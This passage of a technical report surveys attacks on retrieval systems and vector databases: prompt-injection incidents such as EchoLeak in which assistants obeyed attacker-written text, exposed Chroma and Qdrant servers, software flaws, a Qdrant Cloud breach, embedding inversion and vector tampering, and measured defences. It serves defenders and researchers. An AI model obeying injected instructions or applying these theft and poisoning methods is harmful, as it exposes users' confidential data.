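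| Lilli | None in the break-in | No | Missing logins and SQL injection |

In six of the seven cases, the attack depended on the model following text that an attacker had written. Most of these attacks needed the search because it put the attacker's text and the victim's data into the same context. None of the six required a particular embedding model, and a keyword search that returned the same items would have worked just as well. Aim Labs came closest to exploiting the latent space, in an experiment with altered characters that it did not use against Copilot. The collision attacks on commercial semantic caches are better evidence of a weakness in embeddings.

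The distinction affects which fixes would have helped. Encrypting the stored vectors would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot had to retrieve readable text to answer the employee. Keeping outside emails away from confidential files would have blocked EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, whose instructions came from a link. Lilli needed login checks and safe handling of database queries, whether it searched by embedding or by keyword.

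## Internet scans, software flaws and the Qdrant Cloud breach

CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's assistant through web addresses that required no login. Several security firms have searched the internet for vector databases with the same fault. Their scanners contact huge numbers of IP addresses and identify databases by their replies, and some then request the contents. A reply shows that a database is reachable, but the database is open only if it returns data without a login.

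### Databases open to the internet

In April 2025, UpGuard, a security firm that searches for leaked data, found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet (UpGuard, 2025). Chroma is an open-source vector database that keeps documents in groups called collections. The researchers requested a list of collections from each database, and then the documents themselves. Of these databases, 406 (35 per cent) returned some data, and the rest gave an error or were empty.

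Most of the 406 were trial set-ups that held little of interest. About 60 per cent had more than one collection, a rough sign that someone had gone beyond the default, and the largest had 4,315. Several held descriptions of flats and hotels in and around India, which a chatbot would give to any visitor. One held customers' support chats, apparently loaded by a marketing service for online shops to improve its chatbot.

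Chroma requires no login unless the operator turns one on, and a stranger who can read an open database can often change it too. UpGuard built a demonstration in which an attacker uploads misleading documents, removes correct ones and replaces others with text that sends readers to a site the attacker controls. This is easier than planting a document that has to outrank the genuine ones, because the attacker can delete them.

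UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes a case from the same spring, in which one company's data was exposed in another firm's open Chroma database. The database belonged to My Jedai, a Russian firm with fewer than 15 employees, and was on a server in Estonia. My Jedai's customers upload documents to make their own chatbots, and the database held 341 collections of them. One collection contained survey answers from 571 designers in a programme run by Canva, an Australian design-software company, with their email addresses, countries and complaints. UpGuard found the survey answers by searching the text for "gmail.com", but could not tell how they had reached My Jedai. My Jedai closed the database a day after UpGuard wrote to it.

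The designers' answers would help a fraudster write a convincing email in Canva's name. Other collections were more useful to an intruder because they held support chats from Russian technology companies, with links to development systems and file servers.

Other searches give examples instead of totals. In August 2024, Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* reported about 30 vector-database servers containing corporate or private data. The data included financial records, job applicants' CVs and an engineering firm's private emails. The researchers could also have altered the patient information behind a medical chatbot. In February 2026, LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* described an open Qdrant database containing more than a hundred pages of internal documents on uranium mining. LeakIX, which scans the internet continuously,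 also looks for several other vector databases but gives no count of them.

Orca Security, a cloud-security firm, also gives no count, but it found an open vector database that gave it a way into other organisations. The database held a company's support tickets, and in some of them customers had sent working passwords so that support staff could investigate a problem. Orca only had to read the tickets to get these passwords, which it used to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms. Orca and some of the other firms sell products that detect exposed databases, so they have an interest in publishing their worst cases.

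*2 Million Hosts Exposed*, FoxxeLabs' summary of research by the security firm TrendAI, reports that 2,500 Chroma servers were exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. That is more than twice UpGuard's earlier number, but it may include servers that were online only briefly during those four months, and it covers all reachable servers, not only open ones.

In September, Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2 per cent, or roughly 700, had an HTTP login. The total covers AI endpoints in general, so it does not show how many vector databases were exposed. The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open, because an application can check a password or key without using HTTP's own login. When UpGuard's researchers tried to read data from the databases they reached,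 they got nothing from about two-thirds of them.

Attacks on MongoDB, an older kind of database, give some idea of what can happen to exposed vector databases. ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026) summarises a study by the security firm Flare, which found 208,500 reachable MongoDB servers. About 3,100 of them, or 1.5 per cent, had no protection. The share for Chroma was more than twenty times as high, though the number of open servers was much smaller. Intruders had already wiped nearly half of the unprotected MongoDB servers and left notes demanding about $500 to $600 in bitcoin. The same intruders could also search for vector databases, but none of the vector-database surveys measured how many servers intruders had already entered, and counting ransom notes would miss those who only copied the data.

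Scans also miss a great deal. They can't reach a database on a company's private network, which an intruder with an employee's account may be able to query. A hosted database that requires a key looks safe to a scanner even if an attacker has stolen the key. Some organisations add vector search to ordinary databases such as Postgres, and a scanner may count these only as Postgres databases.

Counts of exposed servers can differ enormously, even for one program. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that researchers had found 175,000 public servers running Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own computers. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, the security firm Rapid7 found only 7,675 on 10 November. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Rapid7 also looked for earlier intruders, and judged from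 the names of the models that 55 per cent of the servers showed unauthorised activity. A similar check on vector databases would be more useful than another count.

### Flaws in the software

A login protects a database only if the software enforces it. Researchers have recorded flaws in several vector databases and in the programs that connect to them. The most useful way to compare these flaws is by what an attacker gained.

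In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer published a flaw in Chroma, CVE-2026-45829. According to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*, an outsider could use it to run programs on the server without logging in. Turning on Chroma's login would therefore not have helped. An intruder could then read whatever the database program can read, which normally includes the stored text.

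HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma's developers on 17 February and had tried to reach them three more times by mid-April. An independent researcher had reported the same flaw in November 2025, according to Orca Security. Chroma released a new version shortly before the flaw became public, but it was unclear at the time whether that version fixed the problem.

Orca also reports that about 73 per cent of the Chroma databases exposed to the internet were running vulnerable versions. This figure is based on version numbers and does not show how many servers were successfully attacked. LeakIX notes that such counts include patched servers that still display an old version number and miss vulnerable servers that display none. HiddenLayer also recommended a different way of running Chroma, which it considered safer, so the version alone does not show whether a server was at risk.

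A flaw in Qdrant gave attackers less control but needed very little access. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) records that someone with read-only access could add text to arbitrary files on the server. Organisations give a chatbot a read-only key so that an attacker who takes over the chatbot can't damage anything, and this flaw removed that protection. MITRE's *Qdrant affected by arbitrary file write via `/logger` endpoint* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.6 out of 10 but rates the attack as complex. Qdrant fixed the flaw in version 1.16.0.

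**Keys and administrative access.** AnythingLLM, the RAG application that Raelijohn and colleagues tested, gave its Qdrant key to anyone who requested it, without requiring a login. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* reports that the developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-24477, in version 1.10.0 and that nobody had confirmed an attack. If the database accepted outside connections, anyone with the key could read, change or delete the stored records. The database would have been working correctly and would have treated that person as the application.

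Legit Security found a similar problem in Flowise, a program for building AI applications. A flaw let the company's researchers bypass the login on 438 of 959 servers, where they found keys for OpenAI, GitHub and the hosted vector database Pinecone. A scan for open databases would not have found those Pinecone accounts.

Milvus, another open-source vector database, had a login bypass in 2025 (CVE-2025-64513) and another in February 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) rates the later flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. By default, Milvus opened a second network port for monitoring, and a stranger could use it to reach the database's functions without logging in. A strong password on normal connections would not have protected the data. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the flaw.

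**Reading data through a search.** Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw, the type of error that CodeWall reported in Lilli. The affected module adds vector search to Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, and keeps the vectors in Postgres. It did not properly clean the values used to filter search results. Ordinary keyword searches have such filters too. An attacker with no account could have read all non-public data and changed some of it. The Drupal security team rated the flaw critical on 9 September, but described the attack as complex and its use as theoretical.

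A flaw in nextcloud-mcp-server, which connects AI assistants to the file-sharing system Nextcloud, let outsiders delete or corrupt vectors in Qdrant. CraftedSignal's *Unauthenticated Vector Data Deletion in nextcloud-mcp-server via CVE-2026-55640* (2026) attributes the flaw to a secret that the program should have required at start-up but left blank by default. The original files would still be in Nextcloud, but an assistant that searched by vector might no longer find them. An employee who asked about a safety procedure could get an answer based on the remaining documents, with no sign that one was missing.

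All of these are familiar programming errors, and none depends on how a model arranges meanings in its vectors. There is also little evidence of how often intruders use them. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, count 2,130 flaws in AI-related software in 2025, up 34.6 per cent in a year, but such a rise partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws. Microsoft's researchers examined real attacks on exposed AI systems and found intruders collecting credentials and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe break-ins through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models. Such a program holds keys to many other services, and an intruder can sell or use those keys immediately.

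### The break-in at Qdrant Cloud

The company behind Qdrant also runs databases for customers, on servers it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 3 December 2026 its security team noticed suspicious activity in this service. Antipov gives the details from the company's notice to customers.

The intruders had broken in at the end of November, at least three days earlier, with stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate its operations. These gave them administrative rights over part of the system that manages the cloud service. There they obtained more credentials, which gave them access to the systems that run customers' clusters, the groups of machines that hold each customer's database. Qdrant has not explained how the first credentials were stolen.

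The intruders kept interfering after Qdrant detected them. From 15:10 to 15:55 UTC on 3 December, a change to database credentials disrupted the web console and the cloud API. It also stopped some customers from downloading software for Hybrid Cloud, in which Qdrant's service manages databases that run on the customer's own machines. Qdrant restored the services by resetting the compromised credentials.

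Qdrant then revoked the intruders' access, tightened network restrictions and expanded its logging. The cloud providers' response teams joined the investigation. Customers were advised to replace their keys, look for unexpected connections or changes in their databases, and beware of fraudsters posing as Qdrant staff.

On 6 December Qdrant announced urgent maintenance in Microsoft's Southeast Asia region (*Security maintenance*, 2026). Each cluster there would be unavailable for about 30 minutes that afternoon while the company replaced the underlying machines. Clusters in other regions and Hybrid Cloud were unaffected. The announcement does not mention the break-in, so the work may have been part of the response or a separate precaution.

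Qdrant has confirmed the administrative access but has not established that anyone copied data from customers' clusters. The number of affected organisations is also unknown. The intruders' credentials would have let them read the directory of Qdrant Cloud users, and the system kept no record of such reads, so Qdrant cannot rule out the theft of names and email addresses.

The customers' databases had presumably checked keys properly all along, and an internet scan would have found nothing wrong with them. But someone with administrative access to the underlying systems might be able to alter records as well as read them. Legit Security warned in 2024 that an intruder could edit only the vectors and leave the readable text alone, which would be extremely hard to notice. A customer who looked through the records would see the correct text, but searches would return the wrong documents. The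 Black-Hole Attack needs this sort of access. Nobody has reported such tampering at Qdrant, and customers who still have the text can check for it by recomputing some of the vectors.

### Reading the payload instead of decoding the vectors

The researchers did not report inverting an embedding in any of these scans. They didn't need to, because the payloads contained the text. Orca's researchers call the belief that a vector database holds "just embeddings" a dangerous blind spot.

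Reading stolen text takes far less effort than reconstructing it from vectors. Suppose an intruder gets into a database with a million chunks of 1,000 characters, each stored with a vector of 1,536 32-bit numbers. The text comes to about 1 GB and the vectors to about 6.1 GB. At 100 megabits per second, copying the text takes 80 seconds and copying the vectors takes about eight minutes. The intruder can then read the text immediately and search it for passwords, names or mentions of redundancies. Inverting the vectors would take about 48 days on one graphics card, at the speed Elaasar and Lopes measured on much shorter texts, and would seldom recover a chunk of this length word for word.

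Inversion matters when the intruder gets vectors without text. Some operators store only a document number in the payload and keep the documents in another system with its own permissions. Others encrypt the text but leave the vectors unencrypted, because the database has to compare them. In either case, an intruder who copies the database can't read the documents directly, and the vectors may be the best remaining source. The rest of the payload can still reveal a lot without any inversion, for example through a file name like "Leeds redundancies March final".

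Removing the text from only the most sensitive records protects them less than it appears to. If a database holds 99,000 ordinary records with text and 1,000 confidential ones without, the thief gets about a hundred times as many matching pairs of texts and vectors as ALGEN needs.

A company may also send vectors to an outside firm, such as a search host or an analytics service, while keeping the documents on its own systems, and may believe it is sharing no personal data. The outside firm's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems, can try inversion. The Canva survey shows how little a company may know about where its data ends up. If the outside firm computes the vectors itself, it has already received the text, so inversion would reveal nothing new.

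Logs and backups usually get too little attention. A system may record the vector of each user's question, perhaps to measure search quality, even if it discards the wording. Questions are the easiest texts to invert because they are short, and a lawyer's questions over a month can reveal a planned takeover as clearly as the documents do. A backup may also keep vectors after the original text is deleted. An organisation that deletes a former employee's file but keeps last year's copy of the index still holds the file's vectors.

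Face and voice templates are another exception, because a login system can discard the original photo or recording and keep only the vector. Orca found facial-recognition records linked to employee profiles in its search of open databases. If such records contain templates without photos, a thief could use inversion to reconstruct the faces and then identify them from the profiles.

Incident reports are unlikely to show how often thieves use inversion. Once thieves have copied the vectors, they can recover the text on their own machines, where the victim's logs don't record it. The victim might find out only if the recovered text turned up somewhere, and even then it would be hard to tell from text that had leaked directly.

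## Experiments on protecting stored vectors

A company may never find out that a thief has inverted its stolen vectors, so the protection has to be in place before the theft. The value of a protection depends on how much an attacker can still recover, how well the search still works, and how much storage, delay or effort it adds. The usual measure of search quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks its first ten results.

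It also matters whether the thief has a stolen disk or backup, controls the running server and can read its memory, or has only an employee's login.

### Adding noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each entry of a vector before storing it:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here φ(x) is the ordinary embedding of a text x, ε is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the scale of the noise.

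GTR-base produces vectors of length 1 with 768 numbers, so a typical entry has a size of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. With λ = 0.01, the added noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. Random noise is almost at right angles to the vector, so the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors is about 1/√(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 0.96. This slightly shrinks the similarity scores of all documents alike. Beyond that, a document's similarity to any one question changes by only about 0.01, so most search results keep their rank.

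Morris and colleagues tested this defence against vec2text in 2023. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2 per cent and BLEU fell to 13 per cent of its original value. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five collections, using 1,000 questions and 1,000 documents from each. They found the same trend, with the best balance at λ = 0.01, but warned that a badly chosen scale can easily damage the search.

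*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens. ROUGE-1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many single words the reconstruction shares with the original.

| Noise scale λ | nDCG@10 | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 80.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 55.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 5.1 | 0.36 |
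| 0.02 | 0.206 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

At 0.01, vec2text recovered almost no word sequences correctly, but single-word overlap was still more than a third. Morris and colleagues had cautioned that an attacker can still learn, say, a patient's area of treatment even when the BLEU score is low.

### Why noise stops one attack and not another

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with ZSinvert, which needs no training for each embedding model. They gave it noisy vectors from four models and let it query the models without noise. F1 for shared words was 50–62 at a noise level of λ = 0.001 and 50–60 at λ = 0.01. It dropped to 30–38 only at λ = 0.1, where GTR-base's search quality is close to zero.

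The two attacks use the stolen vector differently. Suppose vec2text has a guess whose vector has a similarity of 0.99 to the true one. The difference between the two vectors then has length √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14, and the corrector uses that difference to correct the guess. Noise at λ = 0.01 adds a random error of length 0.28, twice as long as the difference, and the corrector's training included no such errors.

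ZSinvert only has to pick the closest of several candidates. Without noise, the true text scores 0.01 higher than the near miss. Noise at λ = 0.01 typically changes that gap by 0.01 × 0.14 = 0.0014, far too little to reverse the order. At λ = 0.1 the typical change is 0.014, so the near miss often wins. Document search also picks the closest candidates, so it is hard to add enough noise to stop ZSinvert without ruining the search.

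Noise therefore protects exact wording much better than it protects content. On 32-token web passages embedded with GTR-base, noise at 0.01 cut vec2text's ROUGE-1 from 0.91 to 0.40 in Feng and colleagues' tests, while ZSinvert's F1 stayed at about 54 out of 100. ROUGE-1 and F1 are not identical, but both measure shared words, and ZSinvert, the less precise attack, seems to do better once there is noise. Morris and colleagues suggested that vec2text might regain accuracy if an attacker retrained it on noisy vectors. The tests above all used versions trained on clean vectors.

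### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a formal guarantee achieved by adding noise, requires that replacing one text with any other changes the probability of any given output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so the output is only weak evidence of which text produced it.

In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) calibrated noise to meet this guarantee. At ε = 1, nDCG@10 was at most 0.011, so the search no longer worked. Search quality matched that of a system without such noise in only three tests, all at ε = 32,768. At that setting, someone with the original vectors could match at least 99.5 per cent of the noisy ones to their sources.

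Kim and colleagues tested their Zero2Text attack against a looser guarantee, under which the permitted factor, e^(ε × distance), grows with the distance between the two texts' vectors. One of their two mechanisms adds Laplace noise with a length of about d/ε, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The table shows its effect on medical abstracts.

| ε/d | Length of the noise | Similarity to the original vector | Zero2Text's BLEU-2 |
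|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 1 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 11.7 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 | 7.0 |

Even noise equal in magnitude to the vector barely hindered the attack. The other mechanism gave nearly the same results. At the strictest setting, ε for a vector of 1,536 numbers is 384, which puts no practical limit on what an attacker can infer. For two texts whose vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the guarantee allows the probability of producing a given noisy vector to differ by a factor of e³⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁶⁷.

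Kim and colleagues did not measure search quality under these defences. Noise of length 1 spread over 1,536 numbers would shift a document's similarity to a question by about 0.03, and noise of length 4 would shift it by about 0.10. Search would probably lose some accuracy at the first noise level and most of it at the second. If so, Zero2Text fits the same pattern as ZSinvert.

### Rounding the numbers

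Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks a vector of 768 numbers from 3,072 bytes to 768. Operators already use it to save space, so using it as a defence would save money rather than add an expense.

Seputis and colleagues scaled each vector so that its largest number became 127, rounded every number to the nearest whole number, and reversed the scaling before the search. For example, if the largest number is 0.127, then 0.0364 becomes 36, which becomes 0.036 when the scaling is reversed. They then attacked the rounded vectors with vec2text.

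| Collection | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

A second way of rounding, which spreads each vector's full range over 255 steps, gave almost identical results. Rounding protected the short questions least.

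The drops are surprisingly large for such small errors. If the largest number in a vector is 0.15, the total rounding error has a length of about 0.009. Noise at λ = 0.001 is three times as long, yet it only lowered BLEU from 80 to 55 in Feng and colleagues' test. The size of the rounding error may therefore not fully explain the drops. Seputis and colleagues note that earlier researchers also found rounding effective.

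They also point out that an attacker could train on rounded vectors, though they did not test this. It would probably work, because the rounding rule is not secret and attackers can apply it to their own training data. A rounded vector also still takes up 6,144 bits, more than eleven times what a 32-token sentence needs. ZSinvert might not need any changes, because errors this small would almost never change which of two candidates is closer.

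Product quantisation compresses vectors much further. It cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index number of the most similar entry in a shared list. Kurilenko compressed vectors of 192 numbers into 48-byte codes. Someone with the codes and the list could rebuild vectors with an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, and these kept 67 per cent of each vector's ten nearest neighbours. With 24-byte codes, the similarity was 0.84 and the share of neighbours kept was 38 per cent. An organisation that publishes such codes to speed up searches is therefore publishing approximate copies of its vectors.

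### Secret scaling and secret rotations

Some defences transform every vector with a secret that leaves the search results unchanged. One proposal multiplies all vectors by a secret number s, to confuse an inverter trained on vectors of length 1. Feng and colleagues dismiss it because an attacker can divide each stolen vector by its own length:

s e / |s e| = e

The payroll memo's vector from the worked search, (0.6, 0.8, 0), becomes (4.2, 5.6, 0) when s is 7. Its length is now 7, and dividing by 7 restores the original.

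A secret rotation still works after this step because it doesn't change lengths. As with face templates, though, a thief with enough pairs of original and rotated vectors can work out the rotation. Kurilenko tried this on vectors of 192 numbers. With 50 known pairs, the estimated rotation was poor but good enough to pick the right document out of 10,000 for 72 per cent of the vectors tested. With 100 pairs, the right document was picked every time, and with 192 the recovered rotation was practically exact.

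Kurilenko also gave the attacker a collection of 100,500 paragraphs that included the sources of 500 protected vectors. With 100 known pairs, the attack found the right paragraph for 99.8 per cent of the 500 vectors. When the collection did not include the sources, the best matches shared few words with them. An attacker without the sources could still try inversion, since undoing the rotation leaves ordinary vectors. The matrix that Chen and colleagues fit in ALGEN can account for a rotation without an extra step.

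SHARD, Kurilenko's own scheme, sorts the vectors into groups and rotates each group differently. With 256 groups, an attacker whose known pairs were scattered across the store needed 8,192 pairs, instead of 32, to identify 90 per cent of the records. That is still only 32 pairs per group, so an attacker who targets one group and has pairs from it gains almost as much as before. Search quality, measured by nDCG@10, stayed within 0.009 of the original.

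Part of each vector has to stay unrotated to guide the search, and a thief can use this part too. In a test with vec2text, hiding the rotation cut F1 from 0.67 to 0.24, but an attacker with eight known pairs and a large unrotated part regained much of the lost accuracy. Choosing new rotations after a theft does not prevent new records from being matched to stolen ones, as the unrotated part alone linked at least 99.96 per cent of the records that appeared in both versions. Kurilenko does not present SHARD as a cryptographic guarantee.

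### Encryption that preserves distances

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption adds limited noise to a secret transformation. If one document is clearly closer to a question than another, it remains closer after encryption, though documents at nearly equal distances may swap order. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested an implementation alongside two schemes that use secret transformations to keep departments' documents apart.

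All of them worked well as access control. They cut the share of returned chunks that the user had no right to see from about 86 per cent to zero, and the protected search kept at least 91 per cent of the original top ten results.

The protections were much weaker at hiding the vectors. The attacker was an employee who had obtained pairs of original and protected vectors from another department with the database provider's help. With 200 to 400 pairs, this attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce 80 per cent of the original top-ten results. The same procedure needed 300 pairs when there was no protection, so keeping the transformation secret made the attack hardly any harder. Longer vectors did not help, because most of the variation lay in relatively few directions. In vectors of 1,024 numbers, 291 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

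The attacker could also forge questions that the database accepted as coming from the other department. This took 500 to 1,800 pairs when each department had its own secret transformation. In one scheme, all departments shared the same rotation, and only an added marker differed between them. Employees could learn that rotation from their own department's vectors, so they needed only one pair from the target department.

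Nouyep and colleagues describe this as a test of what protection remains if pairs leak, which may never happen. They measured recovered search results, not recovered text. Even without any pairs, a provider could sort the stored vectors by department almost perfectly, because the transformations that separate departments also make each department's vectors distinctive.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) applies a learned transformation to the question before it leaves the user's computer. This cut vec2text's BLEU from 52.5 to at most 2.6 and reduced recall over the first 300 results by about 1 per cent. The method helps protect employees' questions from a search provider the company doesn't trust, but it doesn't protect a document store that has been stolen.

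### Ordinary encryption and deleted vectors

Standard encryption such as AES prevents an inverter from recovering anything from stored vectors, but a database cannot compare vectors encrypted this way. According to Li and colleagues, the major vendors encrypt only disks and network connections. The database program decrypts the vectors to search them and holds them in memory unencrypted.

Disk encryption stops a thief who takes the disk without its key from reading it. This matters even for records that the organisation believes it has deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a Chroma database. The database no longer returned those records, but all 500 vectors were still in its index file. FAISS, a widely used search library, offered no way to delete vectors from the type of index they tested.

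Vec2text recovered 25.5 per cent of the people's names and 46.4 per cent of the places from the deleted vectors of 98 Wikipedia biographies. Some of those names might have been guesses, so the researchers also picked 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered at least one name or place from nine of these records. The attack recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand.

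Their remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and vec2text could then recover nothing, even from old copies of the encrypted file. The method depends on the key really being gone, and Chakraborttii and colleagues found that SQLite, a common small database, can leave a deleted key readable on the disk.

### Searching without letting the server read the data

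Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it cannot read. In the design that Kurilenko measured, the user's computer encrypts the question's vector q, and the server multiplies it by each stored vector v:

Enc(q) · v = Enc(q · v)

The result is an encrypted similarity score that only the user's computer can decrypt. This hides the question from the server, but the stored vectors are not encrypted, so the documents are not protected if someone steals them. The server also sees which documents it is scoring. Encrypting both sides would hide the documents' vectors, but Kurilenko considers that it requires too much computation for searching a million documents.

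Searching is slow even when only the question is hidden. In a search of a million documents, the user's computer first used a compressed index to narrow them to 40, and the whole process took about 0.6 seconds. Under SHARD, scoring 128 documents took 2.4 to 2.7 seconds on a single machine, and sending the server's 30 MB reply over a 100-megabit connection would add about 2.4 seconds. Packing several encrypted vectors together cut the upload by 74 to 87 per cent but raised the calculation time to about 3 seconds. The top result did not change in any of the 315 trials.

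With secure hardware, a protected area of the processor decrypts and searches the vectors, out of reach of the machine's administrator. The processor works on unencrypted numbers, so the delay should be far shorter than with homomorphic encryption, though Kurilenko did not time this option. The organisation has to trust the chip's maker and the software inside the protected area. The way that software uses memory may also reveal something about the search.

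### Shadow Queries

Feng and colleagues published their own defence in September 2026. For each document, a language model writes ten different questions that the document could answer. The database stores the vectors of those questions, in shuffled order, instead of the document's vector. A separate list records which document each vector belongs to. When an employee's question resembles one of the ten, the system looks up the document.

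The defence is for organisations that keep their vectors with an outside host. It assumes that the host's staff, or someone who breaks in, can read the vectors and query the embedding model. Feng and colleagues tested it on ten collections, with documents cut to 32 tokens. The effect on nDCG@10 ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038. nDCG@10 rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on full-length scientific abstracts.

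Vec2text's average ROUGE-1 was 0.91 without a defence, 0.40 with noise at λ = 0.01, and 0.27 with Shadow Queries. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for the ten vectors that belonged together, invert each one, and ask a language model to reconstruct the document from the results. This raised the average to 0.34, and to 0.45 on the worst collection.

These scores make the defence look stronger than it is. They compare the recovered text with the document, but the stolen vectors now encode questions. The questions had a ROUGE-1 of only 0.19 to 0.33 with their documents, about the same as vec2text's output, so the attack may have recovered many of them nearly word for word. A question can reveal confidential information. One published example asks whether raising the level of a particular protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma, which is a main finding of the abstract it came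 from. "When do the Leeds redundancies take effect?" would reveal just as much. Across the ten collections, between 48 and 80 per cent of a document's words appeared somewhere in its ten questions.

The defence also multiplies the number of vectors by ten, so storage for a million chunks at 1,536 numbers each grows from about 6 GB to 61 GB. A language model has to read every document once, so a company that wants to keep its text away from outsiders must run that model itself. The company must also keep the list linking questions to documents away from the host, or a thief could use it to group the ten vectors without guessing.

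### Which thief each defence stops

| Defence | Thief with the disk or a backup | Thief controlling the running server | Thief with a valid login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Stopped, if the key is elsewhere | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Destroying the key to deleted vectors | Cannot read deleted records | Cannot read deleted records | No effect on live records |
| Noise or rounding | Loses exact wording, keeps much of the content | Same | Not stopped |
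| Secret transformation, with its key outside the database | Slowed until a few hundred pairs leak | Same, and can often tell which vectors belong together | Not stopped, and may supply pairs |
| Homomorphic encryption of questions | Can read the stored vectors | Cannot read questions | Not stopped |
| Secure hardware | Stopped, if the disk holds only encrypted data | Mostly stopped | Not stopped |
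| Shadow Queries | Learns likely questions, not full wording | Same | Not stopped |

The table covers only vectors. Noise, secret transformations and Shadow Queries make no difference to someone who has the database if the payload stores readable text beside the vectors.

None of these defences stops an intruder who logs in with an employee's account, because the system has to find the right documents for that account and show them in readable form. The transformations that Nouyep and colleagues tested can limit the intruder to one department's documents, but an ordinary permission check can do that too.

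## Official guidance, data protection law and security practice

Permission checks are also the first measure that OWASP recommends for vector databases. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software, including applications built on language models.

### OWASP's advice and the evidence for it

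OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes five risks: unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, embedding inversion, data poisoning and unwanted changes in the language model's behaviour. The last can occur without an attacker. In OWASP's example, a chatbot gives a student with debts correct but less empathetic advice after it starts using retrieved documents.

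OWASP recommends that organisations restrict each user to the data they are entitled to see, accept documents only from trusted sources, review and label data before combining it, and keep search logs that nobody can alter.

The risks have some experimental support. OWASP cites two studies on inversion, including Song and Raghunathan's from 2020, and the ConfusedPilot attack on Microsoft's Copilot as an example of poisoning. It cites no evidence that the four measures work, so they rest on its contributors' judgement. None of the measures is specific to inversion. Access control makes vectors harder to steal, but does not affect what a thief can do with them. The entry also leaves out encryption, replacing old keys and deleting vectors.

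OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. The entry on vectors has kept its scope but dropped from eighth place to ninth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security company. For the first time, OWASP checked its contributors' vote against records of real incidents. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

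These records are a poor guide to inversion. Vulnerability databases list faults in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and an attacker who has stolen vectors can invert them on their own computer without exploiting a software fault. The records may also undercount prompt injection. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on the incident data alone, but it came first in the vote. OWASP attributes the low count to good defences, but it could also be low because many attacks never reach a vulnerability database.

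In March 2026, OWASP (2026) also released a longer guide to data security in generative AI. The guide lists 21 risks and grades the measures against each as foundational, hardening or advanced. It has separate entries for "Vector Store Platform Data Security" and "Inference & Data Reconstruction", a useful distinction because a company could secure its database perfectly and still send the vectors to a partner that inverts them.

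The new top ten includes a table that links its risks to nine other frameworks. These include MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and a NIST profile of generative AI risks. The table helps a security team fit vector databases into its existing programme, but it is not further evidence that an attack is likely.

FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, warns in *Information Leaked to Vector Store* that prompt logs and caches, as well as vector databases, can expose sensitive information through inversion or inference. It recommends access control, encryption and auditing for all of them.

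Neither OWASP's vote nor its incident records show how many organisations take these precautions. Internet scans provide only partial evidence, because they cannot show whether a company's private database checks permissions properly.

### Whether an embedding is personal data

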